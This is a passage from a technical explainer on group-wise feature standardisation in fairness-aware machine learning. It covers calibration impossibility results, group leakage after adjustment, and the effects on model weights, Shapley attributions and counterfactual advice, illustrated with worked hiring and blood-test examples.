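- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
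- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

They prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof needs only a little arithmetic. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of everyone else, and suppose both are the same in each group. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the group averages give two equations:

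0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score that nearly meets all three requirements must either predict nearly perfectly or apply to groups with nearly equal base rates.

In the hiring example with a real gap, the success rates are 65% in A and 33% in B, so a calibrated score must average 65% in A and 33% in B. Group-wise standardisation gives both groups an average of 49%, so the score cannot be calibrated within groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that equal overall averages also conflict with the second and third requirements taken together. If successful people had the same average score in both groups, and unsuccessful people did too, the group with more successful people would have the higher overall average.

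Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a similar result for yes/no decisions. It involves the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people above the cut-off who really have the outcome. If p is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the share of people with the outcome whom the classifier misses, then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

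This formula implies that two groups with the same PPV and FNR but different base rates must have different false positive rates. In Chouldechova's data on the COMPAS risk score, the rearrest rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. Equal PPVs and FNRs would therefore have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times that for White defendants.

Such gaps matter when a high score brings a penalty. Chouldechova shows that if everyone rated high-risk receives the same extra sentence, the average difference between groups is that extra sentence times the difference in their rates of high ratings. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS rated 42.3% of Black defendants and 22.0% of White defendants medium or high risk. If that rating added a year, these Black defendants would have served about 2.4 months longer on average than the White defendants.

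These theorems show that something has to give, but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation for the total, which holds for any yes/no outcome and any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole:

miscalibration + imbalance = MSE × (share of A among people with the outcome − share of A among people without it)

Miscalibration measures how much more often members of A have the outcome than members of B with the same score. Imbalance measures how much higher A's scores are than B's among people with the same outcome. Both are averages that give more weight to scores or outcomes that are common and occur in both groups. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0.

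In the hiring example with a real gap, A makes up 66% of the people who would succeed and 35% of those who would fail. The equation gives these results:

| Model | MSE | Miscalibration | Imbalance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw marks | 0.148 | 0 | 0.0464 | 0.0464 |
| Group-wise scores | 0.177 | 0.0784 | −0.0228 | 0.0556 |

With raw marks, the total consists entirely of imbalance in A's favour. Group-wise standardisation replaces this with a smaller imbalance in B's favour and a large miscalibration. The total rises by about a fifth because the predictions are less accurate.

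Elzayn and Goldin found similar shifts when they tried several standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and to raise the total. Adding informative features, by contrast, made predictions more accurate and reduced the total. The equation adds signed quantities, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, and a small total does not prove that a model treats anyone well. Elzayn and Goldin also stress that the equation can't be used to decide which kind of unfairness is worse.

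### Restoring calibration, and what it costs

One repair is to give the model the group label as an extra input. In the hiring example with a real gap, the true log-odds are 1 + 2z in A and −1 + 1.6z in B. A model that receives z, the group label and their product can learn both formulas exactly. It then makes the same predictions as the model trained on raw marks and gives the same hiring rates, 69% in A and 27% in B, so the group-wise standardisation has no effect.

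In the blood-test example, restoring calibration moves the cut-off in the opposite direction from centring. A reading of 1 means a 50% chance of disease in the group with a base rate of 50%, but a 20% chance in the group with a base rate of 20%. If the doctor treats everyone with a calibrated probability above 50%, the cut-off in the 20% group rises from 1 to 1.69. In that group, the true positive rate falls from 84% to 62%, the false positive rate from 16% to 4.5%, and the share treated from 30% to 16%. The probabilities are calibrated for both groups, but the decisions no longer satisfy equalised odds.

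Including a group label in a model can help the group with the lower readings. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied a model that predicts colorectal cancer partly from the patient's reported family history. The quality of this information varied by race. Adding race as an input improved the predictions and increased the share of Black participants in the high-risk group. The model could learn from outcomes how to adjust for race, whereas group-wise standardisation sets the adjustment without using outcomes.

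The other common repair is to recalibrate the model's scores separately for each group, without changing the model itself. Platt scaling, for example, fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities that match recorded outcomes. Fitting a separate curve for each group can change how members of different groups rank against each other, but it normally preserves the ranking within each group.

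*Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues, 2026) tested this on records of about nine million hospital admissions in Ontario. The model predicted which patients would stay in hospital after they no longer needed acute care. A single Platt curve for everyone cut the average calibration error from 0.323 to 0.138 but increased the differences between groups.

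The researchers then fitted separate curves for patients from areas with high residential instability, where more people live alone or rent, and for everyone else. The calibration error for women was now 0.975 times the error for men. The corresponding ratios for rural residence and residential instability were still between 1.21 and 1.36, outside the researchers' acceptable margin of 20%. Separate curves for women and men nearly equalised the errors by sex but did less well for residential instability. Correcting calibration for one grouping can therefore leave another worse off. A ratio near 1 also shows only that two groups have similar errors, which may both be large.

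### Making fair decisions from calibrated scores

The theorems don't always rule out combining calibrated scores with equal error rates, because calibration is a property of scores and error rates are a property of decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) describes a procedure that produces calibrated scores and uses them to make yes/no decisions with equal error rates, and applies it to COMPAS scores.

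In the blood-test example, suppose the laboratory reports only two scores for each group, one for readings above 1 and one for the rest. The calibrated scores are 0.84 and 0.16 in the group with a base rate of 50%, and 0.57 and 0.05 in the group with a base rate of 20%. A doctor who treats everyone with a score above 0.5 then treats exactly the people with readings above 1, so both groups have a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%.

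This is consistent with Chouldechova's formula, because the PPVs differ (84% and 57%). It is also consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' result, because ill people still get higher scores on average in the group where the disease is more common. But the scores now carry less information. A patient with a reading of 1.1 and one with a reading of 3 get the same score, though the second is far more likely to be ill.

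Some decision-makers care more about how people given the same decision turn out than about error rates. A lender might want approved applicants to repay equally often in every group, and rejected applicants to have been equally likely to repay if approved. A single cut-off on calibrated scores usually doesn't achieve this. In the hiring example with a real gap, the raw-mark model was perfectly calibrated within groups, yet 82% of the people hired from A succeeded, compared with 70% of those from B, because more of A's members were far above the cut-off.

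Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, give a method for finding the most accurate decisions that pass this test. They applied it to FICO scores, which American lenders use to judge credit:

| | Most accurate rule | Rule with equal predictive values |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 88.2% | 86.8% |
| Approved applicants who repay, White | 91% | 91% |
| Approved applicants who repay, Black | 79% | 91% |
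| Rejected applicants who would have repaid, White | 20% | 23% |
| Rejected applicants who would have repaid, Black | 13% | 23% |

The new rule achieves equality partly by making rejections less accurate in both groups. It must also make some decisions about White applicants at random, because no cut-off for that group would produce the figures needed for equality. In a second test, which predicted income in California with sex as the protected attribute, accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 81.7%.

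Like group-wise standardisation, the method requires each person's group as an input at decision time. Benger and Ligett also warn that the more groups there are, the less likely it is that any rule will satisfy the requirement for all of them.

### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration within groups does not make a score mean the same thing for everyone, because every person belongs to many groups at once. Many writers defend calibration within groups by claiming that it does.

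Hu describes a set of people who all receive a risk score of 8, meant to indicate an 80% chance of the outcome. The outcome occurs for 80% of the Black people, the White people, the 20-year-olds and the 35-year-olds, but for 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. Emily, a 20-year-old White woman in the set, has an 80% chance if one treats her as White or as a 20-year-old, 67.5% if one treats her as a woman, and 70% if one uses all three facts. Calibration by race doesn't determine which of these figures is the right one for her.

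A person's probability depends on which group one compares them with, and there is no agreed way to choose the group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Some researchers respond by calibrating scores within many overlapping groups, an approach called multicalibration. Hu replies that this narrows the problem without solving it. Unless a model predicts perfectly, one can always define a group for which it is miscalibrated, such as the people it gets wrong.

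Hu adds that the usual defence of calibration is self-defeating. Someone could know that calibration by race makes scores comparable between individuals only if they knew that race was the right reference class for each of them. But anyone who knew the right class for each person could look up the probability for that class and would not need the assurance that calibration is supposed to give.

Calibration by group ensures only that a score is right on average for each group checked, but that is still useful. In the hiring example with a real gap, a score of 0.50 covered people from A with a 73% chance and people from B with a 27% chance, so anyone who knew a candidate's group could make a much better prediction. Calibration by group rules out this error, though others may remain for age, sex or any combination of traits.

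Hu's objection also applies to group-wise standardisation, and at an earlier stage, because the analyst has to choose the groups before training begins. A 70-year-old woman has one z-score among women, another among 70-year-olds and a third among 70-year-old women. Standardising equalises the averages only across the groups the analyst chose.

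## Can the model still tell the groups apart?

Group-wise standardisation can make a person's group either harder or much easier to infer from the features. In an experiment with recorded job interviews, it hid much of the information about gender in people's voices and faces, but made gender almost perfectly predictable from their words. A model that can infer the group may be able to undo the adjustment.

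### How to measure it

Researchers measure group predictability by training a second model to predict each person's group from the classifier's features. They usually report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the second model ranks a random member of group A as more likely to belong to A than a random member of group B, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

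In the running example, ranking people by their raw marks gives an AUROC of 0.78. After group-wise standardisation, the marks of both groups follow the same bell curve, so no model can do better than 0.5 from the marks alone.

A model with several features can also tell the groups apart by how the features vary together. In the earlier example, where two features have a correlation of 0.2 in one group and 0.8 in the other, ranking people by any weighted sum of the features gives an AUROC of 0.5. But a person's two z-scores tend to be closer together in the group with the higher correlation, so ranking people by the distance between them gives an AUROC of 0.70.

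A model that has the group label can undo the adjustment, as in the hiring example with a real gap. A model that can predict the label from other features can do the same, so it matters how predictable the group is.

### The video-interview experiment

Booth and colleagues tested the adjustment on automated video interviews, in which software rates recorded answers. They recruited 733 people, mostly students in their later years of university, who answered six questions for a generic team-leader role. Trained research assistants, usually four per interview, rated how strongly they would recommend hiring the person and how well the person would do the job. The models predicted the average of these ratings.

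The researchers then kept all 262 men and chose 262 of the 465 women so that the two groups had nearly the same average rating. Selecting the top 10% by the human ratings would have given an adverse impact ratio of 1, so any gap in the models' selections came from the features or the training rather than the ratings.

The features included about 5,650 for words and phrases, 125 for the voice and 250 for facial expressions and movement. The models were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Booth and colleagues trained three versions:

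- **Pooled:** they used pooled standardisation.
- **Within gender:** they used group-wise standardisation, with men and women as the groups.
- **Features removed:** they trained a forest to predict gender, deleted the ten features it relied on most, and repeated this until none were left. They then kept the set of features whose AUROC for gender was closest to 0.5.

They ran each version 100 times with different random splits of the data, and the table gives the averages. Accuracy is the rank correlation between predicted and human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The accuracy gap is accuracy for women minus accuracy for men. The adverse impact ratio is calculated for an employer that selects the top 10%.

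| Features | Version | Gender predictability | Accuracy | Accuracy gap | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Pooled | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Words | Within gender | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Words | Features removed | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Voice | Pooled | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Voice | Within gender | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Voice | Features removed | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
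| Visual | Pooled | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Visual | Within gender | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Visual | Features removed | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| All | Pooled | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 |
| All | Within gender | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| All | Features removed | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

Standardising within gender removed much of the information about gender from the voice and visual features without reducing accuracy. But it added information about gender to the word features, and the model that used all the features had the same problem.

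The adjustment barely changed the other results. With all the features, accuracy stayed at 0.46, the accuracy gap went from 0.09 to 0.10, and the adverse impact ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.81. The top 10% of 524 people is 52, so that rise amounts to about one more person being selected from the gender with the lower selection rate.

Even the remaining gap between the ratio and 1 is not very informative, because the lower selection rate is always divided by the higher one, so chance differences pull the ratio below 1. If an employer picked 52 of the 524 people by lottery, the ratio would average about 0.82. Only the visual features gave ratios far below 0.82, and for those features the adjustment closed only a small part of the gap.

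Removing features hid gender much better and, when all feature types were combined, eliminated the accuracy gap. But it reduced accuracy from 0.46 to 0.38. Only 8 of the 125 voice features were left. The paper reports that no visual features were left but still gives results for that version, so those results are hard to interpret.

Booth and colleagues advise against standardising within gender because it barely changed the accuracy gap or the adverse impact ratio, and because the United States bans adjusting test scores by group. They prefer removing features, in a model that uses either words alone or all the features together.

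The experiment had limits that matter for this advice. The interviews were mock ones, the raters were not professional recruiters, and all the models were random forests. The matching also gave men and women similar average ratings, so the forests could gain little from using gender to predict a person's rating. That may be why it did so little damage that gender could be predicted almost perfectly from the words.

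### Why the words gave gender away

Booth and colleagues attribute the result for words to known differences in how men and women use language. A model might still recognise each group's typical combinations of words after the adjustment, which could explain why predictability did not fall, but not why it rose from 0.73 to 0.99. The explanation below is an inference from the arithmetic of the adjustment, not a finding of the study.

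In the earlier example of degrees, a yes/no feature took four different values after group-wise standardisation, which revealed each person's group. The same happens to a feature that is only a weak clue at first. Suppose 30% of group A and 50% of group B have it. The SDs are then 0.46 and 0.5, which gives these values:

| Answer | Raw value | Adjusted value in A | Adjusted value in B |
|---|---|---|---|
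| No | 0 | −0.65 | −1 |
| Yes | 1 | 1.53 | 1 |

The raw feature has an AUROC of only 0.60, but the adjusted one identifies everyone's group with certainty.

This happens even if the groups hardly differ. If a share p of a group has the feature, a "no" becomes −√(p/(1 − p)), which differs for every value of p. Suppose 79 of 262 men and 80 of 262 women use a phrase. The raw feature is almost useless for guessing gender, with an AUROC of 0.502. After standardising within each group, people who do not use the phrase get −0.657 if they are men and −0.663 if they are women. A person would probably overlook that difference, but a decision tree can split at −0.66.

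Word counts behave similarly. Booth and colleagues weighted each word by how often the person says it, with lower weights for words that many people say. The weight is 0 for words the person never says, and most people never say most words. Group-wise standardisation turns that 0 into −μ_g/σ_g, which is one number for all the men who did not say the word and another for all the women who did not.

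For example, suppose a word's weight has a mean of 0.02 and an SD of 0.10 among men, and a mean of 0.03 and an SD of 0.12 among women. People who did not say the word have a weight of zero, which becomes −0.20 for men and −0.25 for women, so a single split at −0.225 separates these men from these women. The split may misclassify some people who did say the word, but a forest can also split on thousands of other words.

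The same reasoning fits the results for voices and faces, where gender became harder to predict from the features. Measurements such as loudness vary continuously, so two people rarely have exactly the same value, and no single value can mark a whole group.

### Experiments on the same effect

Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this effect in *Confound-leakage* with a closely related adjustment that is common in medical research. To remove the influence of a variable such as age or sex, researchers fit a straight line that predicts each feature from that variable, then subtract the prediction from the feature. If the variable has two values, this is the same as subtracting each group's mean. Hamdan and colleagues point out that a yes/no feature then takes four values.

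In their main tests, Hamdan and colleagues removed the influence of the variable that the model had to predict. When that variable has two values, the results show how well a model can identify a person's group from features with the group means subtracted. One test used two yes/no features from heart patients' data. A decision tree with 117 nodes (splits and end points) reached an AUROC of 0.74 before the adjustment, and a tree with only five nodes reached 0.99 after it.

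The adjustment itself adds information about the group, rather than uncovering a pattern that was already in the data. To check this, the researchers shuffled each feature randomly among people before adjusting it, which destroys any link between the feature and the group. On data about bank customers, a decision tree predicted the group with an AUROC of 0.48 from the shuffled features and 0.99 from the same features after adjustment.

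The adjustment's effect depended heavily on the type of model. Across ten standard datasets, it improved the predictions of decision trees on eight and of random forests and neural networks on seven each. (A neural network combines many simple units to fit curved and irregular patterns.) Logistic regression, a linear method, predicted worse after the adjustment, as the researchers had expected.

Rounded numbers, such as ages in whole years and questionnaire scores, can cause the same problem. In one simulation, a random feature became strongly predictive after the adjustment only if the researchers had first rounded it.

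The model could also tell the groups apart in the running example if the test gave only whole marks. One mark is 0.1 SD in A and 0.125 SD in B, so a z-score of 0.3 could only come from A and 0.375 only from B. A tree would need dozens of splits to make full use of this, so the risk is smaller than with a yes/no feature.

Continuous features can also leak group membership if their distributions have different shapes in the two groups. In one of the paper's examples, one group's values had two peaks and the other's had a single narrow peak. Subtracting each group's mean moved the single peak into the gap between the other two, where a tree could easily separate it.

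Hamdan and colleagues studied a model that diagnosed attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from speech recordings. Adjusting the features for age, sex, education and depression raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86, but the model was probably detecting depression, which was more common among the patients with the disorder. When they shuffled the features and adjusted them for depression alone, the AUROC was still 0.84.

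*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a similar result for a model that predicted scores on a cognitive test. Adjusting for sex, age and education made the predictions better instead of worse, and the paper concludes that information about these traits had leaked into the features. The improvement was small, so this is weaker evidence than the shuffling tests.

### How a tree can undo the adjustment

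A tree could use such a leak in the hiring example with a real gap. Suppose the classifier receives the test score and the yes/no feature that 30% of A and 50% of B have, both standardised within groups. The yes/no feature has nothing to do with the job. Its adjusted values, in ascending order, are −1 (B), −0.65 (A), 1 (B) and 1.53 (A), so a tree can separate the groups completely with three splits, at −0.8, 0 and 1.25.

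The tree can then use a different cut-off on the test in each branch. The best cut-offs are a z-score of −0.5 for members of A and 0.625 for members of B, and both correspond to a raw mark of 55. The tree therefore selects 69% of A and 27% of B, the same proportions as it would without standardising the marks by group.

A linear model gives each feature a single slope, so its score can only rise or only fall along the sequence B, A, B, A. It cannot pick out just the second and fourth values. More generally, *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing information from data, proves that if every group has the same average on every feature, no linear model can predict the group better than a constant guess. This holds for any convex measure of error, including squared error and the one logistic regression uses.

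If the error measure is convex, the average error in a group is at least as large as it would be if everyone in the group received the group's average prediction. As shown earlier, a linear model's average prediction is the same in every group when the feature averages are equal. The model therefore does no better than one that gives everyone the same prediction.

The guarantee does not cover predictability measured by AUROC. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can have an AUROC different from 0.5 even when the group averages are equal, because AUROC depends on how the score ranks people and not on average error. In the example, ranking people by the adjusted yes/no feature gives an AUROC of 0.65, higher than the raw feature's 0.60.

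A logistic regression trained to predict the group would not detect this, because the feature gets no weight when the group averages are equal. But a classifier trained to predict job performance might give the feature weight for other reasons, and its selection rates could then differ between groups.

Linear tests have missed large leaks in practice. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) studied word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, for 7,500 words associated with men and 7,500 associated with women. A linear classifier could tell the two sets apart perfectly. After the researchers removed the two directions most closely related to gender, its accuracy fell to 50.2%, about the same as guessing. Nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender even after they removed 30 directions.

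*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* reports the same problem with chest X-rays. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and uses it to make a diagnosis. In an exploratory test, the researchers tried to remove information about the patient's sex from the representations of a network that detects oedema (fluid in the lungs). Before this, the best of their test models could identify sex with an AUROC of 0.96.

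After one method matched the groups' moments (summary figures such as means and variances), sex could still be predicted with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.85, depending on the settings. Group-wise standardisation also matches moments, but only each feature's mean and variance. Another method brought linear tests close to chance, but nonlinear tests still reached 0.83 to 0.91. The researchers trained each of the 51 versions only once and caution that the results do not show that any method fails in general.

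### Is it right to hide the group?

A feature can reveal a person's group because it is relevant to the outcome. In the blood-test example, the disease affects 50% of one group and 20% of the other. A perfect test for the disease would predict group membership with an AUROC of 0.65, because an ill person is more likely to come from the first group. Reducing the AUROC to 0.5 would require making the test worse.

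*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* argues on these grounds that hiding group membership is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. The researchers used five standard tables of personal data and two diagnostic tasks on chest X-rays. To widen the difference in base rates, they deleted half the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them. They then trained models whose representations were distributed as similarly as possible in both groups, which is a stronger requirement than equal means and SDs.

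The table shows four of the seven tasks, with each figure before and after the change. The error-rate gap measures how far the model is from equalised odds. The last column is the model's AUROC on its actual task.

| Task | Group predictability | Gap in selection rates | Error-rate gap | Gap in positive predictive value | Task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, Dutch census | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.71 |
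| Income, Adult data | 0.93 → 0.58 | 0.40 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.18 → 0.49 | 0.89 → 0.79 |
| Rearrest, COMPAS data | 0.68 → 0.56 | 0.21 → 0.02 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.23 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.64 |
| Oedema, chest X-rays | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.15 → 0.01 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.16 | 0.84 → 0.83 |

Hiding the group brought selection rates close together in every task. In the Dutch data, it also created a large gap in error rates where there had been almost none, which is new bias in the paper's sense. The error-rate gap grew in four of the seven tasks and shrank in the other three, COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. The gaps in positive predictive value and calibration grew in all seven. The paper's claim is therefore well supported for calibration and predictive value, but hiding the group does not always make error rates less equal.

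A classifier that selects the same share of two groups must make some errors if their base rates differ. If it selects a share s of a group in which a share π has the outcome, its error rate in that group is at least the difference between s and π. With the same s in both groups, the two error rates must add up to at least the difference between the base rates. In the hiring example with a real gap, the base rates are 65% and 33%, so any classifier with equal selection rates has error rates that total at least 32 percentage points.

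The researchers also tried hiding the group only among people with the same outcome. In the Dutch data, this left group predictability at 0.68 but reduced the error-rate gap to 0.03, with a task AUROC of 0.89. They conclude that developers should limit group information to what is needed for accurate and fair prediction, rather than try to eliminate it.

Even when group membership is easy to predict from a model's representations, that does not prove the model treats the groups differently. When the researchers used another method to hide sex in the X-ray representations, test models could still predict it with an AUROC of 0.95, but the gap in selection rates for oedema was only about 7 percentage points.

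### Checks before using the adjusted features

An analyst should measure how well the features predict group membership before and after the adjustment, using at least one nonlinear model such as a random forest. A linear test is nearly useless here because group-wise standardisation makes the group averages equal, so a linear model will almost certainly fail to distinguish the groups. If predictability rises, as it did for words in the interview study, the adjustment has probably added information about the group.

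The analyst should train the test model from scratch on the adjusted features and score it on people who were not in its training data. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed why the model should be new in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained one network to classify the sentiment of tweets while training a second to predict the author's race from the first network's representations. The first network was also trained to make that prediction harder, and the second network's accuracy fell to 49.0%, where chance was 50%. But when they trained a new network of the same design on the finished representations, it predicted race with 56.0% accuracy. When the first network's task was instead to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the new network's accuracy on race was 63.1%.

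Hamdan and colleagues' shuffling test can show whether the adjustment itself is the source of the group predictability. The analyst shuffles each raw feature among all the people, standardises the shuffled values by group, and measures group predictability again. Any result clearly above 0.5 must come from the adjustment. A result near 0.5 is less conclusive, because shuffling also removes differences in the shape of the groups' distributions. In one of the paper's simulations, the test missed a leak that depended on such a difference.

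If group membership is still predictable, the analyst can check whether the classifier uses it by training the same kind of classifier on features standardised across the pooled data and comparing the selection rates. If the groups' raw features differ, but the group-wise version selects nearly the same share of each group as the pooled version, the classifier may have undone the adjustment.

Yes/no features and word counts need separate treatment. The simplest option is to leave them on their raw scale or use pooled standardisation, so that the same answer or count has the same value in every group. In the example, the yes/no feature's AUROC would then stay at 0.60 instead of rising to 1. Any difference between the groups in how common the feature is would remain, and the analyst would have to decide whether it is real or due to measurement bias. This loses little, because group-wise standardisation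 does not reliably equalise selection rates for such features.

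## What do scores, weights and explanations mean afterwards?

After group-wise standardisation, a high score means a person is well above the average of their own group, not that their raw measurements are high. The model's weights also change meaning, as do the reasons and advice a rejected applicant might receive.

### One weight in two groups

In a linear model trained on raw marks, the weight on the test is the change in the score for one more mark. After group-wise standardisation, it is the change in the score for one more SD of the person's own group. In the running example, one SD is 10 marks in A and 8 in B.

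Suppose a logistic regression gives the test a weight of 1.5 and has a constant close to 0. The weight acts on the log-odds of success, so in raw marks it means:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds for one more SD | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Change in log-odds for one more mark | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Effect of ten more marks on the odds | multiplies them by 4.5 | multiplies them by 6.5 |

Both hiring examples, the one with a real gap and the one with measurement bias, give this weight. If the gap is measurement bias, the true log-odds are 1.5z in each group and the table is correct. If the gap is real, one mark adds 0.2 to the log-odds in either group, so ten marks multiply the odds by 7.4. Logistic regression still gives a weight of about 1.5 in that case, because averaging the two groups' true chances at each z-score flattens the curve. The weight then understates the value of a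 mark in both groups, especially in A.

### Explanations compare people with their own group

Many organisations have to explain individual decisions. American credit law, for example, requires lenders to send a notice when they turn someone down (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*). A common tool for explaining decisions is feature attribution, which splits one prediction into a contribution from each feature.

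Shapley values, a popular kind of attribution, come from game theory. In a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up, an employee's Shapley value is the average rise in profit when they arrive, taken over every order in which the staff could arrive. When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, features replace employees and the model's output replaces profit. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the software fills in a baseline value for each absent feature.

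For a linear model with independent features, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) gives a simple formula:

attribution = weight × (person's value − average value)

Group-wise standardisation gives each feature an average of 0 in every group, and therefore in the whole population. A feature's attribution is then its weight times the person's z-score within their group, even if the analyst meant to compare the person with everyone.

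With a weight of 1.5, a mark of 58 contributes −0.3 to the score for someone in group A and +1.5 for someone in group B. The first person would learn that the test counted against them, and the second that it counted in their favour. In a model that adds 0.2 per raw mark, the same mark would contribute +0.6 for both people, relative to the overall average of 55.

The scores of these two people differ by 1.8, and the attributions assign the whole difference to the test, even though both got the same mark. The group label can't have an attribution because it is not an input to the model. To measure the label's effect, the analyst has to explain the full calculation, starting from the raw mark and the label. If the person from A is the baseline for the person from B, the mark then contributes 0 and the label 1.8.

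Attributions can hide the role of a protected trait even when it is an input. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a hypothetical removal company whose model recommends every man and no woman. In the company's data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, one version of Shapley values gives equal credit to his sex and his lifting ability, although the model ignores lifting ability. Three other versions correctly give lifting ability no credit.

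*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reports that auditors sometimes compare average attributions across groups to find out whether a model uses features differently. For a linear model trained on features standardised within each group, every average attribution is zero in every group, so such an audit would find no difference.

### Choosing what to compare with

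Every attribution depends on its baseline, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely offers a neutral one. Merrick and Taly use a model of loan defaults to show how much the choice can matter. The model gave one high-income applicant a default score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. When the baseline was all applicants, the person's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed about 0.00. When it was only accepted applicants, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The second baseline is more useful to someone who wants to know why they were rejected when others were accepted.

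A separate baseline for each group can distort comparisons between people. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the example of one applicant who earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and another who earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. If each group's average is the baseline, the first applicant gets credit for $10,000 and the second for only $7,000, even though the second earns more. If the first group's average is the baseline for both, they get credit for $10,000 and $12,000.

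Popoola and Sheppard show that using separate baselines for the two members of a pair adds a spurious term to the comparison, equal to the model's slope times the gap between the baselines. They therefore recommend one baseline for both. In their example, the model treats income the same way for everyone, and only the explanation is misleading.

Group-wise standardisation builds that term into the score. After an analyst subtracts the group means, the applicant with $60,000 scores higher on income than the one with $62,000. Using one baseline for the converted values would not change this.

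Group averages can still be useful baselines for some questions. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard use them to ask what distinguishes a person from a typical member of a group with the same outcome. They compare each person with each group's average in turn, and train the model so that the two resulting explanations are similar. After group-wise standardisation, an analyst can compare a person only with the average of that person's own group, unless they go back to the raw data.

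Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes attributions should state the baseline. For a group-wise model, that means naming the reference group. For example, it is accurate to tell someone in group A with a mark of 58 that "your mark was 0.2 standard deviations below the average for group A", but it would be false to say "your mark was below average", because the overall average is 55.

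### Advice depends on the group

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as a higher mark. Suppose the cut-off is a group-wise z of 0.5, which is a mark of 65 in A and 54 in B. Someone with a mark of 50 needs 15 more marks if they belong to A and 4 more if they belong to B. Under a raw cut-off of 60, they would need 10 more in either group.

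*Explain it in the Same Way!* (2022) reports that counterfactual explanations can differ significantly between similar people or between protected groups, and proposes a method for keeping them similarly complex across groups. Group-wise standardisation uses a different mean and SD for each group, so the targets in these explanations also differ, and rewording the advice can't make them equal.

The advice looks more equal in standard deviations. An average member of either group must improve by half an SD, which is 5 marks in A and 4 in B. Whether those improvements take the same effort depends on teaching and opportunity, so we can't tell from the marks alone. Applicants also need the advice in marks, and two people from different groups who compare letters will see different targets. Such targets may also count as disparate treatment in law.

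### When two candidates change places

With one feature, group-wise standardisation never changes the order of people within a group. With two or more, it can.

Suppose an employer gives equal weight to a numeracy test and a writing test. Two groups of equal size, A and B, both average 60 in numeracy and 50 in writing. In group A, the standard deviations are 10 for numeracy and 5 for writing. In group B, they are 5 for numeracy and 10 for writing. Candidate P scores 70 in numeracy and 50 in writing, and candidate Q scores 60 in numeracy and 58 in writing.

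If both candidates are in A, P is one SD above average in numeracy and exactly average in writing, for a total of 1.0. Q is average in numeracy and 8/5 = 1.6 SDs above average in writing, for a total of 1.6. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Standardisation | P's score | Q's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, either group | 1.26 | 1.01 | P |
| Group-wise, both in A | 1.0 | 1.6 | Q |
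| Group-wise, both in B | 2.0 | 0.8 | P |

With a cut-off of 1.2, the employer would select only Q if both were in A and only P if both were in B. The groups have the same average on each test, so the reversal comes entirely from dividing by the SDs, which makes a writing mark worth two numeracy marks in A and half a numeracy mark in B. Advice on how to reach the cut-off also reverses. In A, one more writing mark would lift P to the cut-off, while one more numeracy mark would raise P's score only half as much. In B, an extra numeracy mark would help anyone below the cut-off more than an extra writing mark.

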